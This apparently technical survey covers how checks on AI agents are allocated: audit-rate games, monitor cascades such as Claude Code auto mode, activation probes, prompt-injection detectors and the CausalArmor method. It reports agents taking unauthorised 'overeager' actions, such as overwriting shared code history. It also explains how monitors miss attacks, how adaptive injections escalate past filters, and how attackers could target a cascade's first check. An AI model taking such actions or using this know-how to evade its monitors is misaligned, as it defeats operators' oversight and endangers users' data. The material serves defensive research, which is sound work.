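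Working out the best odds takes more computation as the number of routes grows. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. They also give a faster, approximate method. On networks small enough to solve exactly, the defender's result under this method differed from the exact one by an average of 0.43% of the range of possible results, and by at most 4.34%.

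### When an attack stops paying

So far the attacker has always attacked something. If getting caught costs the attacker something, the right odds can make it better not to attack. Let G be the attacker's gain from a successful attack, P the penalty when the defender catches it, and p the chance of that happening. An attack earns (1 − p)G − pP on average, so it doesn't pay when

p ≥ G / (G + P).

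The defender has to catch half of all attacks if the penalty equals the gain, but only a tenth if the penalty is nine times the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a steep penalty. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll has to pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, catching 4.8% of evaders makes evasion unprofitable. If checks miss 10% of the evaders they examine, coverage has to be 5.3%.

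Das and colleagues study people who make false claims for benefits or loans (the "agents" of the title are people). They prove that a larger penalty never makes things worse for an auditor who commits to its audit rates in advance. The result changes if the auditor decides each time whether an audit is worthwhile. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this case with two language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that can check the answers. In equilibrium,

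share of honest answers = (K − c) / (K + F),

where K is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, c is the cost of an audit and F is the penalty for a false alarm. The solver's own penalty doesn't appear. With K at 10, c at 1 and F at 0, a tenth of the answers are bad however severely the solver suffers for them. A harsher penalty does deter the solver at first, but the auditor then finds less to catch and audits less, until cheating pays as well as honesty again.

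A monitor that recalculates the value of each check from recent experience would check less after a quiet month, even if the month was quiet only because the checks were working. An operator can avoid this by fixing the rate of random checks in advance.

### Sampling packets and ordering alerts

Network security had this problem long before AI agents did, because examining every packet of data slows traffic down. In 2003 Murali Kodialam and T. V. Lakshman modelled it as a game. An intruder chooses a route through a network for a malicious packet, and the operator can examine only a limited number of packets per second. The operator should sample at the bottleneck, which is the group of links carrying the least total traffic among all groups where every route must use at least one link. If the bottleneck carries 10,000 packets a second and the operator examines 500 of those packets at random,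 the chance of catching the malicious one is at least 5% on any route.

Security teams also have to choose which alerts to investigate. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) model this as a game against an attacker who knows the team's policy and which alerts it has already investigated, but not which it will investigate next. The team stops an attack if it investigates any alert the attack triggers.

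The method computes the policy in rounds. In each round, one program learns the best way to attack the current policy, and another learns the best defence against the current attacks. The method adds both to its collection, then works out the best random mixture of the collected strategies for each side. It repeats this until neither side can improve. The resulting policy depends on which alerts are waiting and is still partly random.

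For the first test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, on recorded network traffic and scaled up the false alarms to imitate a larger network. Ordinary traffic produced about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, and in one set of tests the team could investigate 1,000. Following Suricata's fixed priorities led to the largest losses. Investigating all types of alert equally did considerably better, and the learned policy's losses were 50% lower than with equal investigation.

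The fixed order failed because the top priority level alone had about 48,100 false alerts per half hour, and a team with a budget of 1,000 never got to the second level. One type of web attack triggered alerts only at the second level, so an attacker could use it every time without risk.

On credit card fraud, the learned policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than treating all alerts equally, because they planned for one period at a time while the attacker planned ahead. Against a simple attacker who picked the most damaging frauds, though, one of these older methods did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy. But the older method's results got nearly 18% worse when a cleverer attacker exploited it. Wrong estimates of how many attacks the attacker could carry out made the learned policy about 5% worse on network intrusions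 and less than 10% worse on fraud.

### Tests with language-model agents

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) have two GPT-4.1 agents play a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposes a deal and can support it with up to four structured claims, such as that the risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits a random share of the proposals, which was 30% in the tests below.

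| Trader's gain and penalty | Claims checked per audit | Share of approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 2 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Gain 2, penalty 1 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 4 | 0.0% |
| Budget test | 1 | 0.6% |
| Budget test | 2 | 1.2% |
| Budget test | 4 | 1.0% |

Checking one random claim seems to have worked about as well as checking all four. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as deterrence, but their own model makes that doubtful. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, deterrence requires catching two thirds of false reports, and random audits of 30% can't catch that many. A trader that followed its incentives should have cheated whenever it could. The share of bad approvals also stayed below 1% in the main test when there were no audits. The trader was therefore probably not very inclined to cheat, so the experiment provides little evidence about how random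 audits would affect one that was.

The theory may be difficult to apply to language models in general. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a language-model agent reacts to the wording of its prompt and isn't the rational player the theory assumes, so a rule designed for a rational player may not change its behaviour. A human attacker who plants text in a web page may be closer to that rational player than the agent that reads the text.

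Penalties have a more direct effect during training, because they change the model. Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together on programming problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, while a third program kept adjusting both their rewards. This reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternative, and by 32% on a separate programming benchmark compared with training on fixed rewards. The opponent here was the solver itself, which tended to guess, and nobody had planted anything in its inputs.

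*CoER* (2026) models indirect prompt injection as a game, which is closer to an agent's situation. The attacker writes text into tool outputs, sees the agent's visible actions and can adapt the next injection to them. However, the agent's moves are messages and tool calls, not decisions about which inputs to check. Kim and colleagues propose security games for allocating reviewers to different uses of a model and for auditing the human feedback used in training, but they report no experiments. None of this work tests how well random checks protect an agent from planted content.

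### Unknown stakes, free retries and very large losses

The best odds depend on what each target is worth, which an operator has to guess. Suppose the second source in the earlier example could really do 6 of damage, not 2. An operator who checks the first with probability 5/6 then loses 5 on average if the attacker picks the second, while the best odds would lose 3.75. Kim and colleagues list estimating such values among the main difficulties for AI systems. The attacker may also value targets differently from the defender. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) gives packet inspection as its example of a setting where the defender knows nothing about the intruder's preferences or abilities.

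Penalties are a bigger problem because the author of a planted web page may be anonymous and in another country, whereas a tax authority knows who filed a return. If the attacker can't be punished, P is zero and the condition for deterrence becomes p ≥ 1, so the defender would have to catch every attack. The attacker's costs lower that requirement only slightly. If each attempt costs $1 and success brings $5,000, the defender must still stop 99.98% of attempts to make attacking unprofitable.

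An attacker who loses nothing can also keep trying. If random checks stop 90% of attempts independently, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 88%. The defender's best answer is to learn from the failures, for example by blocking a sender or fixing the weakness that an attack used. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how long this takes. If there are N possible attacks and testing finds each remaining one with a chance of at least ε per round, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

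N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to remove them all with 95% confidence. This assumes that the list of attacks is fixed, that every repair works, and that no later update undoes a repair. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the agent gets new tools or reads longer documents, the defender may eventually deal with each attack but always be open to some other one.

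An average can also hide a loss that the operator can't tolerate. In the example with two sources, the average loss of 1.67 is a one-in-six chance of losing 10 if the attacker picks the first source. That is acceptable for small invoices, where the losses even out. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* finds that partial inspection could deter smugglers in theory but perhaps not in practice, and that ports would probably have to inspect every container unless they could credibly threaten severe retaliation. Few of an agent's mistakes are that serious, but deleting a company's only backup could end the company, so a random check that usually catches the bad instruction is not enough protection against that.

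## A cheap check on everything and a costly check on what it flags

When a single missed instruction could do irreparable harm, some check has to run every time, but a thorough check may take too many resources to run on everything. Many systems therefore use escalation, running a simple check on every input or action and a thorough one only on what the simple check flags.

### What two stages cost and catch

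If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one costs c₂, and the cheap one flags a share s of all inputs, the average cost per input is

c₁ + s·c₂.

The system stops a malicious input only if both checks flag it, so the share it catches is

r₁ · r₂,

where r₁ is the share of malicious inputs that the cheap check flags, and r₂ is the share of those that the costly check confirms. Suppose the cheap check costs 0.1 cents and flags 10% of inputs, and the costly one costs 5 cents. The average cost is 0.6 cents per input instead of 5. If r₁ is 95% and r₂ is 90%, the system catches 85.5% of malicious inputs.

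A malicious input that passes the cheap check never reaches the costly one, so the costly check can't correct the miss. A false alarm only leads to one unnecessary costly check. Operators therefore set the cheap check to err toward flagging. In the example, a lower threshold might flag 20% of inputs and 99% of the malicious ones. The average cost would rise to 1.1 cents, and the share of malicious inputs that both checks catch would rise to 89.1%.

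How much to over-flag depends on the stakes. If we ignore its own false alarms, the 5-cent check is worth running on a $5,000 invoice when the chance that the invoice is malicious is more than one in 90,000, and on a $50 invoice when that chance is more than one in 900.

Two stages also send fewer false alarms to a person. In the earlier example, one check on 100,000 inputs produced 1,009 flags, nine of them attacks. If a second check clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the attacks, about 58 flags remain, eight of them attacks. Reviewing those takes two hours instead of almost 34.

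The saving is limited if the first check uses nearly as much compute as the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get forbidden information out of a model. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. Passing on less traffic would therefore save little more. People hired to attack this system found serious weaknesses about as often as with a single classifier on everything (five in 569,000 attempts, against two in 226,000). The counts are small, and the single classifier was based on an older model, so this is only weak evidence that the two-classifier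 system lost no protection.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on an agent's actions. Auto mode sorts the actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, and actions the user has chosen to allow. The second contains edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse. Claude Code allows both kinds without running a classifier on them. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and work handed to other agents. Auto mode also suspends broad user rules that would let the agent run any code, because those rules would exempt the most dangerous commands from the classifier.

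Sorting actions by type takes almost no computation, but it causes misses that no later check can correct. If the agent copies a false figure from a web page into a project file, the classifier never examines the edit.

The classifier, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, first produces a single token, either "yes" to block or "no" to allow. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the classifier examines the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only the last instruction in the prompt differs between the two stages, so the second stage can reuse nearly all the computation from the first.

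The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Planted instructions arrive in tool results, so the classifier never reads them and can't follow them. If a line in a file leads the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still block the action because the user didn't ask for it. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because a persuasive one, such as a claim that the user had already agreed, might lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action.

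Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Including tool results and explanations made it worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that the user had plainly asked for.

The design's disadvantage is that the classifier has little information about where the agent's data came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a database or made it up. It also can't detect false data, such as a changed account number on an invoice that the user asked the agent to pay.

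A separate probe scans tool results before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place. A false alarm therefore removes no information, but the protection depends on the agent acting on the warning. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the planted instruction and the classifier then allows the resulting action.

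Teams of agents need extra checks because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. So the classifier checks a task when one agent delegates it, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and attaches a warning to the result if something looks wrong.

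### What the reasoning stage lets through

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| Checks used | False alarms | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, data sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|
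| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast filter flags 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the full system blocks 83%. The reasoning stage therefore blocks 89% (83/93.4) of the overeager actions it reviews. It releases the other 11%, along with about 95% of the harmless actions it reviews. The fast filter misses 6.6% of all overeager actions and the reasoning stage releases another 10.4%, so most of the 17% that get through do so at the reasoning stage.

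In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Longer reasoning may even contribute to this error by giving the classifier more chances to find something that looks like consent.

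The 17.3% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in a sample of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The reasoning stage can only release actions, so it cannot reduce misses, but how many it adds is uncertain. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

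Whether the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous action would do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 10,000 actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 809 false alarms and releases about one dangerous action that the fast filter had flagged. This is worthwhile if the dangerous action does less harm than about 780 unnecessary blocks, but not if it deletes a production database. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to outside destinations, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks.

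An unnecessary block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. With the fast filter alone, it would reach 20 after about 235.

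Retries also give a misled agent more chances to get past the check. If each of three dangerous attempts independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Similar attempts would probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure is likely lower.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The safety company Apollo Research tested the change with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

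### No success in 720 injection attempts

The overeager actions in Anthropic's sample didn't involve an attacker. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection by running 72 scenarios 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as fraud or theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

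This result is mostly due to the models themselves. With auto mode off and no permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the checks had almost nothing left to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that reviewing actions helps. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran in its own automatic review mode.

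If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario are much alike, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which the testers had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Later in August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a chain of actions that, in a few runs, got past auto mode 60% to 80% of the time. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee.

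### Probes as the cheap check

An activation probe can perform the first stage with very little extra computation. A language model already computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) was, by its own account, the first work to combine such probes with language-model monitors.

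When Cunningham and colleagues replaced their first classifier with a probe, the probe sent 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier in a month-long trial. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute per input fell from 0.43 to about 0.055 of what the second classifier uses, an eightfold reduction. The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the original single classifier, but part of that reduction comes from a newer model and faster software. The probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores for the conversations the probe passes on. The system refused 0.05% of real queries.

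A cascade can also send on only the doubtful cases instead of all the suspicious ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on a probe that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, although the uncertainty was wide. Sending more cases eventually increased the error. For a similar system, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that tripling the margin for sending on cases hardly changed accuracy on four of five tasks.

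Probes have trouble with long inputs too. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted them. Probes that took the highest score missed almost none of these attacks, but some flagged 44% or even 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages its score over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

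Another difficulty is that probes for planted instructions can score well without recognising an injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes on tool outputs in AgentDojo. Researchers usually train such a probe to separate the step just after an injection from the other steps of the same run. But injections in the benchmark tend to arrive at predictable points and make the output longer. A simple classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

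Kale and Vishwanath then gave the standard probe two kinds of harmless case. One was the same step of the same task without the injection, and the other was a harmless notice formatted like an attack. The probe flagged 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. After they added such cases to the training data, the rates fell to 17% and 11%. They estimated the effect on a million tool outputs, 1% of them containing attacks. The standard probe would pass 315,000 outputs to the second check, and the retrained one 74,000. At one second per check, that is 88 hours of checking against 21. (All these figures are medians over six models.)

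Much of this difference came from the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal outputs, both probes sent about the same number of cases to the second check. The retrained probe then flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the standard probe flagged 79%. In applications outside the training data, they flagged almost equal shares, 82% and 80%. An operator can therefore gain a lot by setting the threshold on normal traffic, even without a better probe.

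A probe's flag can make the agent itself reason about the possible injection before its next action, as in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). This avoids a second model, but the agent has already read the attacker's text.

### When more reasoning helps

One model can do both the quick check and the slower one. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check a user's message against a list of policies the operator supplies with each request. For each policy, the model decides whether the case is easy or hard and reasons only about the hard ones, so it can flag an obvious violation immediately.

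To teach the model when to reason, the researchers also had it judge the same cases without reasoning. The model earned 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and at most 1 point if the verdict was right either way. It lost 1.25 points if reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one. This resembles Howard's value of information, since the reward is highest when reasoning improves the decision. Without the comparison, the model soon reasoned about nearly every policy.

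The table shows average results for the larger of the two models on six tests. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and 100 is perfect.

| Mode | F1 score | Seconds per message | Tokens produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 89.3 | 2.64 | 116 |
| Reason about hard cases | 90.3 | 7.45 | 669 |
| Always reason | 89.7 | 11.55 | 1,069 |

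Selective reasoning took 35% less time than always reasoning and scored slightly higher, but the model did almost as well without reasoning, in about a third of the time. Reasoning helped mainly on hard policies, where it raised the other model's F1 score from 21.8 to 44.9. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected the larger model's verdict on about 23% of the policies it reasoned about, but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one on 17%.

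More reasoning can make a monitor worse overall. In the same tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.5 with little reasoning and 82.0 with a lot, while its time per message rose from 8 seconds to 63. These tests used messages from users, so the results may not hold for tool outputs.

Another check that takes a lot of work is to predict what an action will lead to. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model make such predictions for four agents doing digital office work and household tasks. In one arrangement, the agent could ask for a prediction and could ignore it. In the other, the agent had to get a prediction for every relevant action and revise actions that looked risky.

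Mandatory predictions raised all four agents' safety scores in the digital tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In the household tasks, Terra's rate of failed actions more than doubled, from 6.1% to 12.7%. Mandatory predictions also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

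Optional predictions lowered the safety scores of two of the four agents in the digital tasks. After asking for a prediction, the agents changed their action about nine times in ten, but the change improved safety in at most a fifth of the cases examined. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, which a simple prompt might do with much less computation.

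### One filter on every tool output

Two stages may be unnecessary if one filter on every tool output works well enough. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue for such a filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. A language model receives the user's task and each tool output, and rewrites the output to leave out any planted instructions. Because the filter runs on every output, an attack can't avoid it by getting past a simpler first check. The agent still receives the rest of the text.

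With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo and from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 74.1% of AgentDojo tasks with the filter and 83.0% without it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which performance had repeatedly dropped and traced only two of the failures to text the filter had removed. On τ-bench, the agent did better with the filter.

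Rewriting a short email takes little computation, but a model that rewrites a 100,000-token log may have to produce nearly that many tokens. Like PISanitizer, the filter targets instructions, so it would probably leave false data unchanged.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that their perfect scores partly reflect weak benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails whether or not it obeys the attacker. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, gives the agent the attacker's tools even if it didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% even without a defence.

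They then built a stronger attack that also escalates, starting with standard injections and moving to more elaborate ones only when those fail. The last step uses a language model that has information about the defence and improves its attempts over ten rounds. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the standard injections never got past the filter, but the full sequence succeeded 30% of the time. Against PromptArmor, which detects and removes injections, the success rate rose from 8% to 75.5%.

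A small detector takes less compute to run on every input, but it is hard to choose the right one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. For five of these detectors, the table shows false alarms at the detector's default threshold and the share caught at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs.

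| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped by false alarms | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

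PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than the ones it had not seen (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. It had been trained on similar inputs, such as tool outputs with planted instructions, although Liu's search found no text copied from either benchmark.

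False alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, but they differed from those on ordinary prose or long documents. Prompt Guard 2 flagged hardly any of the tool outputs in these benchmarks, although it had flagged most of the harmless papers in LongPIBench. Operators can easily measure false alarms on their own agent's tool outputs, which prevents them from choosing a detector that would stop most tasks.

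### When the attacker adapts to the checks

Miss rates on fixed attacks don't carry over to adaptive attackers. A fixed test averages over attacks written in advance, while an adaptive attacker keeps searching for one that gets through and then uses it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences with good results on fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the table as upper limits. Kramár and colleagues also report that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

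In a two-stage system, an adaptive attacker can focus on fooling the first check, because the second never examines what the first passes. If the first check is a public model, the attacker can practise on a copy. Kale and Vishwanath also mention, but did not test, the possibility that attackers could write text that produces harmless-looking activations.

An operator can learn more about what the first check misses by also sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the second check. At auto mode's error rates, the fast filter flags about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions. Sampling 1% of the rest would send about 92 more actions to the second check. The sample would rarely stop a particular attack, but over time it could reveal a kind of attack that the first check regularly misses.

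## Checking only what can drive a consequential action

Most of what an agent reads never affects a consequential action. In the sales-report example, the agent might read 60 tool outputs and then send one email. An instruction planted in one of those outputs does little harm until the agent acts on it. A monitor can therefore wait until the agent proposes a consequential action, and then check only the inputs that led to it. Auto mode's classifier also waits for an action, but it never reads the tool outputs, so it can't trace the action to the input that led to it.

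Waiting also gives the monitor better evidence. A line about deleting old backups is much easier to judge once the agent has tried to delete a backup that the user never mentioned.

### How CausalArmor finds the cause of an action

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, trace an action to its source by leaving things out. The operator lists the privileged tools, such as those that write, send or execute something. When the agent proposes to use one, a language model calculates how likely that action is, given everything in the context. It then repeats the calculation with one piece of the context missing each time. The score of a piece X is the drop in the action's log-probability when X is missing, divided by the action's length:

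Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / |Y|,

where Y is the proposed action, C is the context and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. The pieces are the user's request U and each separate tool output S. The monitor flags a tool output if

Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ.

The operator sets the margin τ. At zero, the monitor flags any tool output that supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes the monitor flag more outputs, and at a very large τ it flags them all.

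Suppose the agent has read a log and a forum thread, and the thread contains a planted instruction to email a password file to an outside address. The table gives invented log-probabilities for two emails the agent might propose, each a 20-token tool call.

| Context | Log-probability, password email | Score | Log-probability, team email | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −6 | | −8 | |
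| Without the user's request | −7 | 0.05 | −38 | 1.50 |
| Without the log | −6.4 | 0.02 | −18 | 0.50 |
| Without the forum thread | −46 | 2.00 | −9 | 0.05 |

If the agent proposes the password email, the thread scores 2.00 and the user's request only 0.05, so the monitor flags the thread but not the log. If the agent proposes the email to the team, the request has the highest score and the monitor flags nothing. With τ at 1.2, the limit for the team email would fall to 0.30, and the monitor would flag the log because the email's explanation of the fault comes from the log.

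Companies that sell access to large models often don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor uses a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, as a stand-in. This works only if the same text influences both models. In tests, stand-ins with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion identified nearly all.

Another model then rewrites the flagged outputs to remove instructions and keep facts. It receives the user's request and the name of the tool the agent had chosen, which helps it recognise the text that caused that choice. The software also substitutes a placeholder for all the reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged output. Then the agent chooses its action again.

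Masking the reasoning is necessary because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claim. In one test, a landlord's notice about a rent increase contained a planted claim that the agent had to make a payment to see the full text. After the cleaning model removed the claim, the agent still made the payment because its earlier reasoning described it as necessary. Without masking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

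### What selective cleaning saves

On AgentDojo, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 3 Pro agent succeeded 5% to 9% of the time, depending on their wording. With CausalArmor, which cleans only the tool outputs it flags, they succeeded at most 0.11% of the time. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 92.8% to 86.6%, and tasks took 1.22 times as long. PromptArmor, which inspects every tool output, was about as safe, but it reduced task completion to 77.3%, a drop more than twice as large as CausalArmor's, and tasks took 1.78 times as long as they did without a defense.

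DoomArena is a harder test. Its 115 tasks imitate customer service for a shop, and the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and can rewrite the product catalogue to suit the conversation. Without a defence, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.87% of the time. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.65%, while benign task success fell from 73.57% to 70.96% and tasks took 1.38 times as long. PIGuard, the trained detector from the earlier comparison, let 5.57% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed only 55.13% of benign tasks. The attacker adapts to the conversation, which is easier than learning how CausalArmor scores influence and writing text to evade it. The attacker can also delete information the agent needs, so the agent may fail to help the customer even when the attack fails.

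In *SpanGuard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested CausalArmor with smaller defence models of about 7 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded 3.33% of the time against one agent and 2.70% against another. Against the first agent, the two attacks that worked best without a defence still succeeded 8.57% of the time. CausalArmor added 0.35 seconds. The researchers' own system, SpanGuard, instead checks every tool output by dividing it into short blocks and having a small model judge each one. It let 0.32% of attacks on the first agent succeed, but it added 3.89 seconds, and under attack the agent completed 74.6% of its tasks, compared with 83.0% with CausalArmor.

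CausalArmor avoids most of the cleaning, but its scoring can take a lot of computation. With n tool outputs, the small model processes n + 2 versions of the context. If there are 60 outputs of 1,000 tokens each, checking a single email means processing 62 versions of about 60,000 tokens, or 3.7 million tokens, compared with 60,000 to read each output once. Benchmark tasks involve few tool calls, so this extra work hardly affects the published times. For long sessions, an operator would have to reuse computation between versions or score only the outputs most likely to matter.

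### The exponential bound and its assumptions

Kim and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds at any of T steps:

P(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β + γ),

where M is the number of malicious actions available. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.23%. With β + γ = 3 it is 2.49, which is no limit at all because a probability can't exceed one.

The result depends on two assumptions holding at every step. The first is that, without the cleaned text, the agent gives the action the user wants a log-probability at least β higher than that of any malicious action. This is reasonable for a capable model if the monitor has found every injection, but an injection it misses stays in the context and may make a malicious action more likely than the user's. The second is that the cleaned text itself favours the user's action by at least γ, which amounts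 to assuming that the cleaning works. The formula therefore shows how quickly the risk falls if detection and cleaning succeed, which it assumes rather than proves.

### Influence and permission

A user can authorise an action without supplying every detail. If the user asks the agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up Alice's account number, the payment depends heavily on the lookup, even though nothing is wrong. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured how such lookups affect their reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, which they based on the published description. They built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same but one necessary value came either from the user or from a legitimate tool.

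Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models (Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B). The score also responded to real violations, such as paying someone other than Alice. But on average, the harmless change of moving the value shifted the score more than a violation did, and no threshold separated the two well.

| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
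|---|---|---|
| Llama, τ = 0 | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama, set to avoid false alarms | 0% | 25.0% |
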